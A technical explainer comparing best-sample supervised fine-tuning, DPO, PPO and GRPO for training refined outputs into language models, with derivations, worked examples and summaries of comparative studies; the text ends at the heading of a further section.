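# Training refined outputs into a language model: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO compared

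## How do the three methods learn from the same judged answers?

In post-training, developers adjust a language model that has already learned to predict text, so that its answers become more useful, more accurate or safer. Much of this work now uses answers that the model itself has written. A program samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the best, or has the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. Either process produces a refined output, which is an answer better than the model would usually give in one try, without changing the model.

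Three widely used methods turn such outputs into a lasting change in the model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the best answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, has the model write new answers throughout training and adjusts it according to their scores.

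The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually saved before training starts, and training discourages the policy from moving too far from it. The judge scores or ranks answers. It can be a person, another language model, an automatic check against a known solution, or a reward model. A reward model is a network trained on people's or models' preferences to give any answer a numerical score.

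### Why train on refined outputs

The simplest refinement is best-of-n, which samples n answers, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. It works well, but generating n answers takes about n times as much compute as generating one, as *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out, and every query needs this extra compute. It can also delay the response. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a mental health chatbot called Ash. The judge could choose only between finished answers, so Ash could not begin to speak until every candidate was complete, which ruled out live voice conversation. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained the judge's choices into the model instead.

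*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the search during training rather than on each input. For example, a service that answers a million queries with best-of-4 generates four million answers. Sampling four answers to each of 50,000 training prompts instead takes 200,000 answers, plus the computation for training, and afterwards one answer per query is enough.

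The second reason is that a trained model can be refined again. Sessa and colleagues note that taking the best of n samples from a model that already behaves like best-of-n is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original. Two perfect rounds of best-of-4 would therefore equal best-of-16, and a third would equal best-of-64, with only four samples per prompt in each round. Real rounds are imperfect, and this calculation doesn't show whether the judge is reliable enough to justify that much selection.

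### One round

Each round starts with a set of prompts. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, which differ because sampling is random, and the judge scores them. For example, four answers to one prompt might score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Some pipelines replace the top answer with a revision, which the policy or another model produces by critiquing a draft and rewriting it. Training then updates the policy, and the next round starts with the updated version.

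The three methods differ in how much of the judge's information they use in training. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the top-ranked answer and ignores the scores. DPO uses two answers and their relative ranking. PPO uses the score of every answer it samples.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give a concrete case of the judging step. For everyday user requests, a reward model scored the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest. For mathematics they had a program that could only mark an answer right or wrong, so they paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. When all the answers to a problem were right, or all wrong, there was no pair to make and they skipped the problem. (A method that compares each answer with the average of its group also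 gets nothing from such a problem, because no answer stands out. Imitation can still train on it if the answers are right.)

### The goal they share

All three methods relate to one objective: make the expected score high while staying close to the reference model. In symbols,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

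Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $r(x,y)$ the judge's score. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts and the answers the policy generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

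The penalty is there because the judge can be wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Past some point, the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

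This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is best, rearrange the objective into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Lambert derives the formula line by line in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

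To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose the reference model can give only the four answers above, each with probability 25%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy gives the first answer 94.6% of the time, the second 4.7%, the third 0.6% and the last 0.03%. At $\beta = 1$, it favours the better answers only mildly, with shares of 35.8%, 26.5%, 21.7% and 16.1%. A policy that always gave the top answer would score 0.9 minus a penalty of $1.39\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 0.76, close to the best achievable value of 0.77. At $\beta = 1$ it is −0.49, far below the unchanged reference model's 0.5.

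A real language model can write so many different answers that nobody can compute $Z(x)$. We therefore have a formula for the ideal policy but can't use it directly, and each method approximates that policy in a different way.

### Imitating the best answer

Best-sample imitation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the model's own top-scored answer as the text to learn. It also goes by the names rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RAFT and expert iteration. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

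$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)=-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy, $y_{\text{best}}$ is the chosen answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. Each update makes the tokens of the chosen answer more likely. Where the judge is a check for correctness, practitioners often keep every answer that passes instead of one.

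The formula contains no score or KL penalty, but Sessa and colleagues show how it connects to the shared goal. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability under the reference model by roughly $n\,p^{\,n-1}$, where $p$ is the fraction of the reference model's samples that the answer equals or beats. This approximation holds when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. With $n = 4$, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer half as likely. The resulting distribution exactly solves the KL-penalised objective for a particular reward, essentially the logarithm of $p$, with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. The number of samples therefore determines $\beta$: four samples give a $\beta$ of one third, and taking more lowers it, which lets the trained model move further from the reference model.

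The remaining difference is the direction of the KL divergence. Fine-tuning on best-of-n samples averages over the target's answers, which penalises the policy for failing to cover any answer the target would write. Maximising the shared goal directly averages over the policy's own answers and penalises those the target would not write. According to Sessa and colleagues, fine-tuning tends to leave the policy spread too wide, while direct maximisation can narrow it too much.

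### DPO: learning from a pair

DPO starts from the exact solution and turns it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

so the ideal policy already contains the scores it was built from, in the form of how much more likely it makes each answer than the reference model does. Next comes an assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that a judge prefers answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and gives one half when the two scores are equal. Only the difference of scores matters. Since both answers reply to the same prompt, the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels, and the one quantity nobody could compute is gone.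 What is left is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and choose the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues thereby replaced two stages, fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it, with a single loss that needs only stored pairs. The policy acts as its own reward model, and its implicit score for an answer is $\beta$ times the log-ratio in the formula.

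A DPO update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with equal weight, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit scores of the winner and loser. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both scores are zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight is then 0.05. The weight shrinks as the policy learns the pair, and falls to 0.01 when the winner's score is 2.2 above the loser's. If the loser's score is higher, the weight grows towards its ceiling of 0.1.

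The DPO loss ignores how strongly the judge preferred one answer, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 is treated exactly like a pair scored 0.51 and 0.49. It also constrains only the gap between the two answers, so the loss can fall without the winner's own probability rising. Lanchantin and colleagues add that, in theory, a fall in the DPO loss does not guarantee a rise in expected reward. The derivation describes where training would end if the preference data were perfect and the model fit them perfectly.

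### PPO: learning from scores

PPO pursues the shared goal directly, by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and video games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied it to a chat-style model. For language models, PPO usually involves four networks, two of which are the same policy and reference model as before. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, describe the other two and how the parts fit together.

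PPO first needs a reward model $R$, trained on preference pairs with the loss $-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$. This is the DPO loss with an explicit score in place of the log-ratio. After training, $R$ stays fixed and can score answers that no judge has seen.

Then, in a loop, the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. PPO treats each token as a separate action with its own reward. The reward for token $t$ is the penalty $-\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole answer. The sum of these penalties over an answer estimates the KL term of the shared goal.

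A raw score is a poor guide to whether an answer should be reinforced, since 0.6 is good on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one. PPO therefore uses a fourth network, the value model, which reads a partly written answer and predicts the total reward still to come. The advantage, $A_t$, is the reward that followed minus this prediction. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone and the answer ends with a score of 0.9. Ignoring the KL penalty, the first token gets an advantage of +0.4. If a sound opening step raises the prediction to 0.8, the tokens after it get only +0.1. PPO can thus credit the part of the answer that earned the reward, provided the value model predicts well. Working systems use a smoothed version of this calculation. The value model is trained alongside the policy to reduce its squared prediction error, and in InstructGPT it started as a copy of the reward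 model.

The policy then trains on the clipped objective, which it maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it wrote the answer. It is updated with every new batch of samples, whereas the reference model usually stays fixed. The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more or less likely the token has become since then. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ commonly 0.2. For a token that had probability 0.10, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms leaves the ratio unclipped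 when an update has moved the token's probability in the wrong direction, so training can still correct the mistake.

The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch of samples, so PPO can make several updates from that batch without changing the policy too much. In Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, removing the clip lowered the average result below that of a random policy, largely because of one task. The KL penalty instead limits how far the policy ends up from where it began.

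### GRPO: an average in place of the value model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original work), and GRPO uses the group's average score as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The KL penalty is part of the loss instead of the rewards. Later users have changed some details. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, don't divide by the standard deviation or scale the loss by answer length, as the original did. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, find that recent work favours GRPO and similar methods over PPO with its learned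 value model. Many newer comparisons therefore test DPO against GRPO, and PPO appears mostly in older ones.

### Offline, semi-online and online

The loss determines how the policy learns from an answer, and the choice of when the policy should have written that answer is largely independent of it. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this timing with one number, $s$, which is how many training updates pass before the copy of the model that generates answers receives the latest weights.

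In offline training $s$ is infinite, so the starting model writes all the answers before training begins. In online training $s$ is 1, so the current policy writes new answers for every update. Values in between make training semi-online; Lanchantin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100. Between refreshes, the generating machines can work in parallel without waiting for the trainer. Answers sampled from the current policy are called on-policy data. In offline training, the data stop being on-policy soon after the first updates because those updates change the policy.

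DPO began as an offline method, and imitation usually runs offline within a round, but both can also run online. The DPO loss works unchanged on pairs that the policy has just generated, and *DeepSeekMath* includes an online version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that differs from the ordinary one only in which model generates the answers. Repeating whole rounds, with new samples at the start of each, is semi-online training with a very large $s$. PPO is less flexible. Its ratio corrects for slightly outdated samples, but in practice users make only a few updates before sampling again.

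### The four answers again

The three methods use different formulas but make the same kind of update. For a sampled answer, each method computes the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely, then multiplies it by a coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the answer's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves the answer out of the update. *DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO this way. *GVPO++* (2026) uses the same scheme, and *LaViDa-R1* (2026) extends it to training on best-of-n samples and to online DPO.

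For the answers scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the coefficients at the first update are:

| Score | Best-sample imitation | DPO on best and worst, β = 0.1 | Policy gradient, average as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1 | +0.05 | +0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.4 |

The last column shows a simplified version of what PPO and GRPO do. Each answer's coefficient is its score minus the average score, 0.5. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 0.29, which gives about +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. If PPO's value model predicted 0.5 at the first token of each answer, PPO would give that token the coefficient in the column. Its coefficients would then vary from token to token.

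The columns can be compared by their pattern but not by the size of their coefficients. A coefficient of 0.05 does not mean DPO learns twenty times more slowly than imitation, because practitioners set the learning rate separately for each method, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall scale of an update.

DPO and the policy gradient give some answers negative coefficients, which many papers call the negative gradient, but imitation never does. Imitation makes the other answers less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, and it does this regardless of their scores. In the earlier imaginary model with four equally likely answers, suppose each answer has one adjustable number. An imitation step raises the first number by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25, so the answer that scored 0.6 falls as fast as the one that scored 0.1. The policy gradient pushes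 the second answer up and the last one down, while DPO leaves the middle two alone. In a real model the answers share weights, so raising one may also raise a similar one.

Jiang and colleagues rewrite imitation as reinforcement learning. The implied reward is zero for every answer except the target, whose reward is one divided by its current probability under the policy. A target that the policy would write one time in a thousand therefore has an implied reward of 1,000. Extreme rewards are less common when the targets are the policy's own samples than when another writer supplies them.

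DPO and GRPO are more similar than their origins suggest. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) describes DPO's update as weighted imitation plus a negative signal, and cites work equating online DPO with GRPO on groups of two. For example, with only the first and last of the four answers, the average score is 0.5, the distances from it are +0.4 and −0.4, and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1. Any two unequal scores give the same +1 and −1, so a group of two loses the size of the preference, just as a DPO pair does. The main remaining difference is DPO's weight, which shrinks as the policy learns the pair.

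The remaining practical differences between the methods are whether the policy keeps writing new answers, whether training explicitly lowers the probability of any answer, and how much feedback the judge has to supply.

| Method | Does it sample afresh during training? | Does it explicitly lower any answer's probability? | What judge does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-sample imitation | Usually only at the start of a round; an online version samples throughout | No | One that can pick the best answer, or pass the correct ones |
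| DPO | Not in its original, offline form; semi-online and online versions do | Yes, the worse answer of each pair | One that can say which of two answers is better; a person will do |
| PPO | Yes, for every batch | Yes, tokens that led to less reward than the value model predicted | One that can score any new answer on the spot: a reward model or an automatic check |
| GRPO | Yes, a group of answers per prompt | Yes, answers that score below their group's average | The same as PPO, but no value model beside it |

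## How far does imitating only the best answers go?

Best-sample imitation aims for a policy whose single answer is as good as the best of n answers from the reference model. We can measure the possible improvement by how often the best of n beats another single answer from the same model. If we draw n + 1 answers and no two have the same score, each is equally likely to score highest. The last answer is therefore the best with probability $1/(n+1)$, and the best of the first n beats it with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94.1% for n = 16.

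Selection also moves the policy away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over best-of-n's own answers, of the logarithm of the factor $n\,p^{\,n-1}$ given earlier, where $p$ is the fraction of the reference model's answers that an answer beats:

$$\int_0^1 n\,p^{\,n-1}\,\log\!\big(n\,p^{\,n-1}\big)\,dp=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, this gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. Going from 4 samples to 16 nearly triples the drift and adds 14 percentage points to the win rate.

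Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. They also proved that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate when a tie counts as half a win. Both bounds are close to the true values when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, and too high when it often repeats itself, as on a question like the capital of France. Suppose a model has only two answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. Selection can at most return the good answer every time, however many samples we draw. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, and the win rate never exceeds 75%, while the expression keeps growing with n.

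The same reasoning shows why two perfect rounds at n = 4 equal one at n = 16. Let $F$ be the probability that one answer from the reference model scores no higher than a given level. The best of four answers scores no higher than that level only if all four do, which has probability $F^4$. For a model that has learned this distribution perfectly, the probability is $F^4$ for a single answer and $(F^4)^4=F^{16}$ for the best of four. For example, if the reference model chooses among four equally likely answers, it gives the top one 25% of the time. One perfect round at n = 4 raises that to 68.4%, and a second raises it to 99.0%, the same as best-of-16.

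### Why real rounds fall short

The calculation assumes that training reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, but the model is trained on only one or a few winners per prompt and has to generalise to new prompts. Sessa and colleagues measured the shortfall on news summarisation with n = 8. The policy's typical answer ranked clearly lower among the reference model's answers when training used only the winning samples than when it also used the policy's own samples.

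In this arithmetic, an answer also wins whenever the judge prefers it, even if people would not. The reward model used in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) agreed with people's preferences on 75.5% of held-out pairs. If the same reward model picks the winners in every round, its mistakes push the trained model in the same direction each time and add up.

Some good answers never appear among the samples. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, four samples will include a correct solution only 3.9% of the time, and sixteen samples 14.9%. So in most rounds, the samples for the hardest problems include no correct solution to imitate.

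### From STaR to BOND

Several groups developed versions of this procedure. STaR (2022) had a model write one chain of reasoning per problem and kept the chains that reached the right answer. For difficult problems, it put the answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) sampled many chains per problem and kept the correct ones. ReST (2023) alternated between sampling from the current policy and improving the policy on those samples.

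RAFT replaced the answer check with a reward model and repeated the rounds until the reward stopped rising. Dong and colleagues stressed that sampling, scoring and training are separate jobs, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, whereas PPO usually needs four. Because the method ranks answers, the scale of the scores doesn't matter. To add a KL penalty, one subtracts it from each answer's score before ranking. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) relied on rejection sampling alone for its early chat models and added PPO later.

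*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats all these variants as ways of learning from best-of-n, but they differ in ways that can affect results. For example, STaR and its relative ReST-EM sample from the latest model at each iteration but retrain from the original weights, as *B-STaR* (2024) notes, while RAFT continues training from the current weights. According to Lambert, little has been published about how practitioners choose prompts and reward models or order the stages.

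BOND (Sessa et al.) trains the policy more directly to match the best-of-n distribution. Its loss is a weighted sum of two KL divergences between the policy and that distribution, one in each direction. Minimising the first amounts to imitating the best of n answers, while the second gives a policy gradient on the policy's own answers, with the logarithm of each answer's rank as the reward. In the summarisation test, using both terms reduced both divergences, which neither term did alone.

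A practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt, one from the policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. The policy imitates the better anchor answer, and its own answer receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. The value log 16 is chosen so that an answer of median quality, which scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, has an average reward of −(log 16)/4, or log ½, the logarithm of its rank. On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, at any of four penalty strengths. Google then used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

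In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) aimed at the same distribution by combining imitation of the best answer with DPO on the best and worst. They report high win rates with little change in aspects of the answers that the judge was not scoring. But both methods also make poor answers less likely, so their success does not show that imitation alone would work as well.

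### A tuned comparison on mathematics

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with rival methods on mathematics problems with known answers, where the judge is nearly free of error. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on prompts from a set of about 860,000 problems. In each iteration, the current policy wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained on all the correct ones, so its data stayed close to on-policy throughout. Xiong and colleagues tuned the batch sizes and learning rate of every method and scored each model by its average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem on three mathematics benchmarks.

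| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not run |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain imitation came within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model and beat iterative DPO by 3.5 points. RAFT++, a modified version, finished 0.2 points behind GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 behind on Llama. The gaps with PPO and GRPO are too small to rank the methods with confidence.

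In theory, the gap should be small. When the current policy wrote the answers and the judge marks each 1 or 0, imitating every correct answer gives the same update as a policy gradient without a baseline. Subtracting a baseline gives wrong answers negative coefficients, but this only reduces the update's noise and doesn't change its average. Real runs differ from this ideal because they draw few samples, reuse each batch for several updates and rescale the loss in different ways.

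After the first update on a reused batch, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. RAFT++ corrects for this mismatch with importance weighting, multiplying each token's update by PPO's ratio $\rho_t$. This weighting can reinforce itself, because a token whose probability has doubled since sampling gets an update twice as large, which raises its probability further. RAFT++ adds PPO's clip to stop this.

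The two parts work only together. Importance weighting without the clip did worse than plain RAFT, while the full RAFT++ gained 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. This conflicts with *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which found that the clip affected less than 5% of the loss and that removing it from PPO made no meaningful difference. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the clip matters because the rare cases it catches are extreme.

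### Fast at first, then overtaken

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed sharply, and GRPO passed it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to falling entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO on both models, and progress slowed once entropy was low. A low-entropy policy produces nearly the same solution every time, so new samples seldom contain a better approach to imitate.

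This can happen even when the judge scores every answer the same. Suppose a policy solves a problem equally often by two valid methods, and all four of its sampled answers are correct. GRPO makes no update, because every answer's score equals the group's average. Imitation trains on all four, and if three happen to use the first method, that method becomes more likely. It will then probably appear more often in the next batch, and after many updates it can displace the other method. Prompts whose sampled answers are all correct become more common as the policy improves.

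Xiong and colleagues also tested the link to entropy by raising the clip's upper limit from 20% to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each batch. On the Llama model, entropy fell less and RAFT++ performed better late in training, so part of the slowdown could be fixed without training on wrong answers.

*AsyncWebRL* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents doing multi-step tasks on websites. RAFT++ performed worse than GRPO on both versions of the model tested, and on one of them its entropy dropped from 0.057 to 0.010, while GRPO's settled near 0.025. Clipping affected about 0.3% of tokens in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. The experiment did not separate the effect of RAFT++'s missing negative updates from that of other differences between the losses.

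### Prompts with only wrong answers

On the Llama model, REINFORCE scored lower than RAFT, 24.2 against 25.9, even though it also used wrong answers, giving them −1 and correct ones +1. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of prompts from REINFORCE's training. Removing prompts whose four answers were all wrong raised the training reward substantially, while removing only the all-correct prompts helped little. Their method Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds, matched GRPO's accuracy with less drift from the starting model. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

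When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, the policy can learn what to avoid but has no better answer to learn from, so the updates are mostly noise. Imitation automatically skips these prompts. GRPO does too, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that skipping them accounts for most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE.

One of their own results fits that conclusion poorly. Subtracting each prompt's average score without removing any prompts also gives every answer to an all-wrong prompt a coefficient of zero, yet it increased the KL divergence and did not improve the reward. The ablation is convincing evidence that all-wrong prompts harm plain REINFORCE, but weaker evidence that GRPO's whole advantage comes from filtering them.

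### Where imitation fell further behind

The gaps were larger in later experiments with exact judges. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a synthetic counting task with only 100 problems. For imitation, the starting model wrote 192 answers to each problem in a single round, and training used all the correct ones. GRPO also drew 19,200 answers in total, but from the current policy over 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each imitation variant and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain imitation's results.

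On problems of mixed difficulty, the starting model scored 67.3%, imitation 69.6% and GRPO 78.8%. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, where it scored 58.0%, compared with 29.0% for the starting model and at most 29.7% for any version of imitation. This is partly because only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for imitation came from hard problems. The model solves easy problems more often, and Chaudhry didn't limit how many answers each problem could contribute.

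Chaudhry also repeated imitation for three rounds, sampling from the latest model each time, on the 73 problems that the starting model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This closed 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead on those problems. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by 2.3 points, only slightly less than that gain. The result is compatible with that of Xiong and colleagues, who resampled at every iteration and used thousands of times more problems, but it does show that a single batch from the starting model can be a poor substitute.

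In another test, imitation did worse than GRPO even with resampling. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates. RAFT sampled from the current policy and made the same number of updates as GRPO, but GRPO scored about 12.6 points higher at every size. The smallest RAFT model chose correctly 32.3% of the time, barely above the 32.1% expected from guessing, and at the larger sizes RAFT's training reward levelled off or fell. RAFT used about a third of GRPO's compute per step for the largest model.

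Imitation may work unusually badly on this task. A model that chooses among a few options is often right by luck, and RAFT then trains on any faulty reasoning that preceded the guess. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives some support for this explanation. On reasoning problems, a second judge rated the steps of each solution and helped select which correct answers RAFT++ would train on. With this filter, RAFT++ beat a version whose only change was drawing eight answers per problem instead of four.

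### When the judge is a learned model

The near-tie on mathematics depended on a judge that could reject every answer to a problem. A reward model that only ranks answers always puts one first, even when all of them are bad, so prompts with only bad answers stay in the imitation data unless someone sets a minimum score.

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues made the most direct comparison using learned judges. They trained Llama and Pythia models to summarise posts and to give helpful, harmless replies. RAFT imitated the highest-scored of several fresh answers, while RLOO, a policy gradient method, compared each answer's score with the average of the others. RLOO did better for every model and dataset, and it used the same samples more efficiently because it learned from all of them. It was also less sensitive to noise in the reward and to changes in the KL penalty. Dong and colleagues had expected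 ranking to make RAFT robust to noise, but they were comparing it with PPO.

The choice of reward model can matter more than the number of samples. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared rejection sampling using an ordinary reward model with rejection sampling using one trained adversarially to be cautious. On a film-review task, the policy trained on the ordinary model's selections beat human-written text 28.4% of the time with 16 samples and 34.2% with 128. With the cautious model, the win rate was 38.2% with 16 samples, and more samples brought no steady gain. When a learned reward model selects the answers, the evidence does not support treating imitation as nearly equal to reinforcement learning.

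### Weighted imitation

Ordinary imitation gives the same weight to a problem the model reliably solves as to one it usually fails. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight during training. The current policy attempts each problem a few times, and the loss on the target answer is multiplied by $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of those attempts that were correct. This weight equals a correct answer's advantage when correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and the baseline is the average score. With two attempts, the weight is 0, ½ or 1.

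The targets, however, are solutions by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, rather than the policy's own best samples. A problem the policy never solves still gets full weight, because the larger model supplies a solution. If the policy imitated only its own answers, it would have nothing to train on for that problem.

Wen and colleagues compared the method with plain imitation of the same solutions and with GRPO, on three sizes of Qwen3 model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracies were:

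| Model size | Plain imitation of the teacher | Weighted imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 billion | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

The weights seem to carry useful information. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the smallest model scored 20.7% with weights from four attempts and 15.2% with random weights of the same average size. Using more than two attempts per problem added little.

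The win over GRPO at 4 billion parameters is harder to interpret. Plain imitation of the teacher already beat GRPO by 5 points and the weighting added only 2.6, so most of the lead came from the teacher's solutions. GRPO also seems to have been a weak baseline, since training with it lowered the model's accuracy on several competition benchmarks, from 9.6% to 5.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Wen and colleagues present their method as an option for when only a few samples can be generated, not as a general replacement for reinforcement learning.

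## What does pushing down worse answers add, and what can it break?

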